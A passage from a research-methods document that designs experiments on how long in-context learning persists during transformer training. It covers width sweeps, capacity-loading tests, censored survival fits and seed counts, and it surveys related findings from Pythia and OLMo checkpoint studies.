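| Normalized lifetime stays flat while the raw lifetime changes | Kinetic account | Fit against simplicity, if size changes only the speed of learning | Change the learning speed at a fixed size |
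| Normalized lifetime falls | Memorization bottleneck | Fit against simplicity, with a weaker penalty on complexity in larger networks | See whether small networks can memorize alone |
| Lifetime is infinite below some size | Memorization bottleneck | Slow memorization | Extend the IWL-only runs |
| Lifetime is infinite above some size | Competition for whatever that sweep enlarged | Larger networks have a better form of ICL | Compare losses on ICL-only data |
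| Neither the lifetime nor the memorization time changes | Norm-based account | Kinetic account | Slow down memorization at a fixed size |

Three of these outcomes fit two explanations even when the measurements are good. The first is a rising ratio, because a wider stream can raise it by reducing crowding or by letting the two strategies use separate dimensions. The heads keep 32 dimensions at every embedding width in this protocol, so larger heads can't cause the rise. If enlarging only the heads also raises the ratio, the strategies probably conflict over what the heads read from the stream.

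A falling ratio could also come from either a memorization bottleneck or a shifting balance between fit and simplicity. If the bottleneck is the cause, the small networks should fail in their IWL-only runs. If they memorize perfectly in those runs, the shifting balance becomes the better explanation.

An unchanged lifetime is probably the hardest result to interpret, because the norm-based account predicts it for networks wide enough to hold both solutions, and the kinetic account predicts it whenever learning speeds are equal. To separate the two accounts, the tester can slow memorization at one size. Gibson and colleagues slowed one part of their network by scaling down its gradient. Adam would largely undo such scaling, so the tester should lower the learning rate of the MLPs instead. If ICL then lasts longer, learning speed matters. The norm-based account does not predict this change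 when there is no penalty on the weights.

An unchanged lifetime could also mean that the data set the timing, as in the kernel theory of Turnbull and Simon.

An infinite lifetime below some size is easy to confuse with a very long one. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit of 7,000 chains in the lifetime formula Gibson and colleagues fitted to their Markov-chain networks applies at width 64 and doubles with each doubling of the width. With 4,000 chains, the lifetime would shrink 11-fold from width 64 to 128, 5.8-fold from 128 to 256, and 4.7-fold from 256 to 512. A tester who saw this steep and uneven fall should add widths below 64, where the limit would drop under 4,000 and ICL should last for good.

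### Loading a network of fixed size

Changing a network's size always changes something besides its free capacity, so a complementary test keeps the size fixed and fills some of the capacity by training the network on an unrelated task at the same time. If ICL fades for lack of capacity, it should fade sooner in the network trained on the extra task.

An extra task with its own sequences takes up storage in the weights, but it adds no signals to the stream while the network is working on the characters. To crowd the stream, the task has to use the same positions as the characters. The tester could add several random codes to the query image, each with a fixed label that the network must also report from its final layer. The network then has to carry information about the codes and the character together.

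Under the simple estimate, a load of *j* permanent signals shortens the lifetime from *q*²*d*/*r* to (*q*²*d* − *j*)/*r*. With a tolerance *q* of 0.5, ICL survives up to 16 signals at a width of 64 and up to 64 signals at a width of 256. A load of 4 signals should cut the lifetime by a quarter at a width of 64 and by only about 6% at a width of 256. This difference is the most useful part of the prediction, because there is no obvious reason why a load that simply disrupted training would do four times as much relative damage in the narrower network.

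The separate-sequence version tests storage. The baseline has about 1.05 million weights, which hold roughly 820,000 bits at 0.78 bits per weight, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier. Forty thousand random associations with 1,024 possible labels take 400,000 bits, about half of that. Under the memorization bottleneck, this load should make ICL last longer because it leaves less storage for the characters. Under competition for the stream, the lifetime should change little, and under the kinetic account, it should follow the memorization time. The tester therefore needs IWL-only runs with the same load to calculate the normalized lifetime.

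The main confound is gradient noise. The extra task adds gradients unrelated to the characters, which disturb weights that both tasks share. Adam makes this worse by shrinking its steps as gradients grow. If the two tasks produce unrelated gradients of equal size, the typical gradient grows by a factor of √2, so the character task learns at about 71% of its usual rate. Noise might also damage the precise attention patterns that ICL depends on, which would make ICL fade sooner even in a network with spare capacity.

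Two control loads help to bracket this effect:

- One uses codes whose labels change at random at every step. The network has nothing to learn from them, but the noise never stops.
- The other uses only 16 codes with fixed labels. The network learns these quickly, and then their gradients nearly vanish.

The real load is between the two controls in noise but requires much more storage than either. If ICL fades sooner under the real load than under both controls, noise is unlikely to be the explanation. The useless codes in the controls still enter the stream through the input and crowd it a little, so the comparison probably understates the effect of crowding. Running the three loads at widths of 64 and 256, on ordinary and IWL-only data with five seeds each, adds 60 runs.

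### Fitting a slope when some runs never finish

The straight-line fit for raw lifetimes on logarithmic axes also works for normalized ones, again with *b* as the slope:

log(normalized lifetime) = *a* + *b* × log(width) + *σ* × noise

where the noise follows a standard bell curve and *σ* is the spread between seeds. A slope of 0 is the kinetic prediction and a slope of 1 is the simple prediction of competition for the stream.

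A run that crosses over contributes the usual bell-curve density to the fit. A run that stops at a ratio of *C* without crossing contributes

1 − Φ((log *C* − *a* − *b* log(width)) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit chooses *a*, *b* and *σ* to maximize the product of all these contributions. Standard survival-analysis software can do this with the lognormal version of the accelerated failure time model.

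Ignoring the cutoff can distort the slope considerably. Suppose the true normalized lifetimes are 4, 8, 16 and 32 at the four widths, a slope of exactly 1, and every run stops at 20. An ordinary line fitted with the last value recorded as 20 has a slope of 0.80. A censored fit requires only that the widest network's lifetime be above 20, which is consistent with a slope of 1. If every run at some width still relies on ICL at the end, a straight line may be the wrong shape. The tester should then extend those runs, or report the share of surviving runs at each width alongside the slope.

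Memorization times vary between seeds, so the denominator is noisy too. A simple way to handle this is to divide by the median memorization time at each size, then repeat the whole calculation many times on randomly resampled seeds. If the log lifetime has a spread of 0.4, the log memorization time has a spread of 0.3, and the two vary independently, the log of their ratio has a spread of √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

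The number of seeds needed at each width is roughly

*n* = (2.8 × *σ* / *b*)² / 2.4

for an 80% chance of detecting the slope at the usual 5% significance level. The 2.4 is the sum of the squared distances of the four log widths from their average.

| True slope | Growth per doubling of width | Seeds per width, *σ* = 0.5 | Seeds per width, *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4 | 14 |
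| 0.25 | 19% | 14 | 53 |

The formula is too optimistic for very small numbers of seeds, and a single seed gives no estimate of the spread, so five is a reasonable minimum. With five seeds and a spread of 0.5, the sweep can detect a slope of about 0.4. Finding no effect would then rule out strong protection by width, but not weak protection.

The spread between seeds may be large. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the logarithm of the time that ICL takes to emerge varies between seeds as much as the initial strength of the attention head's matching does. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, one seed in six takes at least 2.7 times as long as the median. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 100 seeds at each context length to see this long tail, and about 250 near the boundary where ICL either emerges early or never does. Lifetimes may vary less than emergence times, but the pilot should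 measure their spread before anyone settles on five seeds. Gibson and colleagues found a steep divergence in lifetimes using medians over only four seeds.

Using only widths 64 and 512 would keep 90% of the information about the slope with half the runs, but it would hide a lifetime that falls and then rises with size.

### Evidence from families of language models

Some developers release checkpoints saved throughout training for several sizes of the same language model. The best-known model families of this kind are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion, taking about 20 checkpoints from each.

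No published study appears to have measured how long ICL lasts across such a family. *Dual Process Learning* comes close, but it covers only one size, Pythia-1.4B. It tested the model on syllogisms containing tokens the model had never seen, so the model had to rely on the structure of the prompt. Accuracy spiked early and then fell below chance as training continued, which is good evidence that a form of ICL can fade in a real language model.

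In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with Mary. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, John. The preference later reversed, while the 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The reversal recurred in nine more training runs at that size, and related reversals appeared in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

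The wrong preference was strongest at step 2,000 in the 160-million and 410-million models and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion model. This is weak evidence that the larger model follows a faster schedule, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. In a separately trained 160-million model with checkpoints every 50 steps, the wrong preference was strongest at step 2,850, so two networks of the same size differed about as much as networks of different sizes.

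Dahiya and Blondin's evidence suggests a cause other than lack of capacity. They found an attention head that lowers the score of the repeated name in the fully trained model but does almost nothing early in training. Copying its final weights into the early model closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the final preference, depending on the model. The network had stayed the same size and gained a computation that overrode the early one. Copying the repeated name is an error on this task rather than a useful ability, so the result bears only indirectly on ICL.

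*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a clearer difference between sizes in OLMo-2. In one test, each of four labels appeared only once in the prompt, and the measure was how often the model answered with one of them. The 1-billion-parameter model did so on 60% to 73% of prompts up to 315 billion training tokens, and on at most 17% from 839 billion onward. The 7-billion-parameter model was already down to 17% at 42 billion tokens, so it either lost this behavior at least seven times earlier in training or never had it. Each figure comes from 30 prompts, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The larger model probably learned everything faster, and without a separate measure of learning speed, the comparison can't show whether the behavior was shorter-lived relative to the model's overall pace of learning.

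Older work also found abilities declining more in larger models. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, identified eight tasks on which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse during training. On five of them, larger models declined more the longer they trained. One of these is Memo Trap, where the model must follow an instruction instead of completing a familiar quotation, so stored text competes with the prompt much as IWL competes with ICL. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reported that performance on many tasks rose and then fell during the training of Anthropic's models, especially the large ones. Its discussion of prompt injection, where a model should ignore instructions hidden in its input, suggests that the smaller models may not have reached the point of decline, in which case their lifetimes were right-censored in the protocol's terms.

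These results seem to conflict with the idea that size protects early abilities, but other results suggest that it does. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied a version of the flipped-label test to eight text-classification datasets, for example by labeling positive reviews as negative in the prompt. On IMDB film reviews, small models kept to the label meanings they had learned in training, while large models often followed the prompt. Models also switched back and forth between the two behaviors during training, so a tester would have to look for the first switch that lasts.

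Ordinary fluctuation in scores makes it harder to judge whether an ability has faded. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that a 13-billion-parameter model's task scores moved up and down even in the last fifth of training. Averaging the weights or predictions of neighboring checkpoints reduced the fluctuation. A tester who sees one low score should therefore look at the following checkpoints before drawing that conclusion.

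Some ways of using the prompt strengthen during training instead of fading. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up word endings with definitions and asked for a combination that the prompt had not shown. Early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B mostly followed the ending of the most similar example. The requested meaning began to outweigh that example between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion. The 13-billion-parameter model shifted early and then briefly reversed. The definitions change in every prompt, so stored associations can't solve this task, and it lacks the conflict that drives ICL out of the Omniglot networks.

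Yang and colleagues also found that size did not explain which of their 17 models applied the definitions. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied the nearest example, while Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used the definitions. These models differ in training data and methods, so size comparisons have to stay within one model family.

Even within a model family, several dimensions change at once. The 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion Pythia models have 144, 384 and 128 attention heads, so a trend across them can't be attributed to width, depth or heads alone. Released checkpoints also don't include the IWL-only runs needed to calculate a normalized lifetime. A rough substitute would be the step at which each model first classifies reviews correctly without any examples, since this shows how quickly it learned the association that competes with the prompt.

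The small sweep has the opposite limitation. It isolates each dimension but stops at a width of 512, and the smallest LLaMA model is eight times wider, at 4,096. With five seeds and a spread of 0.5, extending the fitted line to that width would predict the normalized lifetime to within a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, but only if the line stays straight, which it wouldn't if ICL stopped fading at some intermediate width.

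Some patterns of training carry over from small models to larger ones. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured how many dimensions three Pythia models' internal representations effectively used on seven benchmarks. This number fell to a minimum early in training in all three models. On six benchmarks, the minimum in the 2.8-billion-parameter model differed from that in the 160-million-parameter model by 4% to 22%. On the ICL benchmark it differed by 41%, possibly because the minimum there was so small. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small transformers of several sizes learned to recall earlier sequences at nearly the same loss, except on one measure where the smallest model differed. If that holds in larger networks, a sweep of small models could predict the loss at which ICL emerges, but neither study shows that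 the time ICL takes to fade would also carry over.
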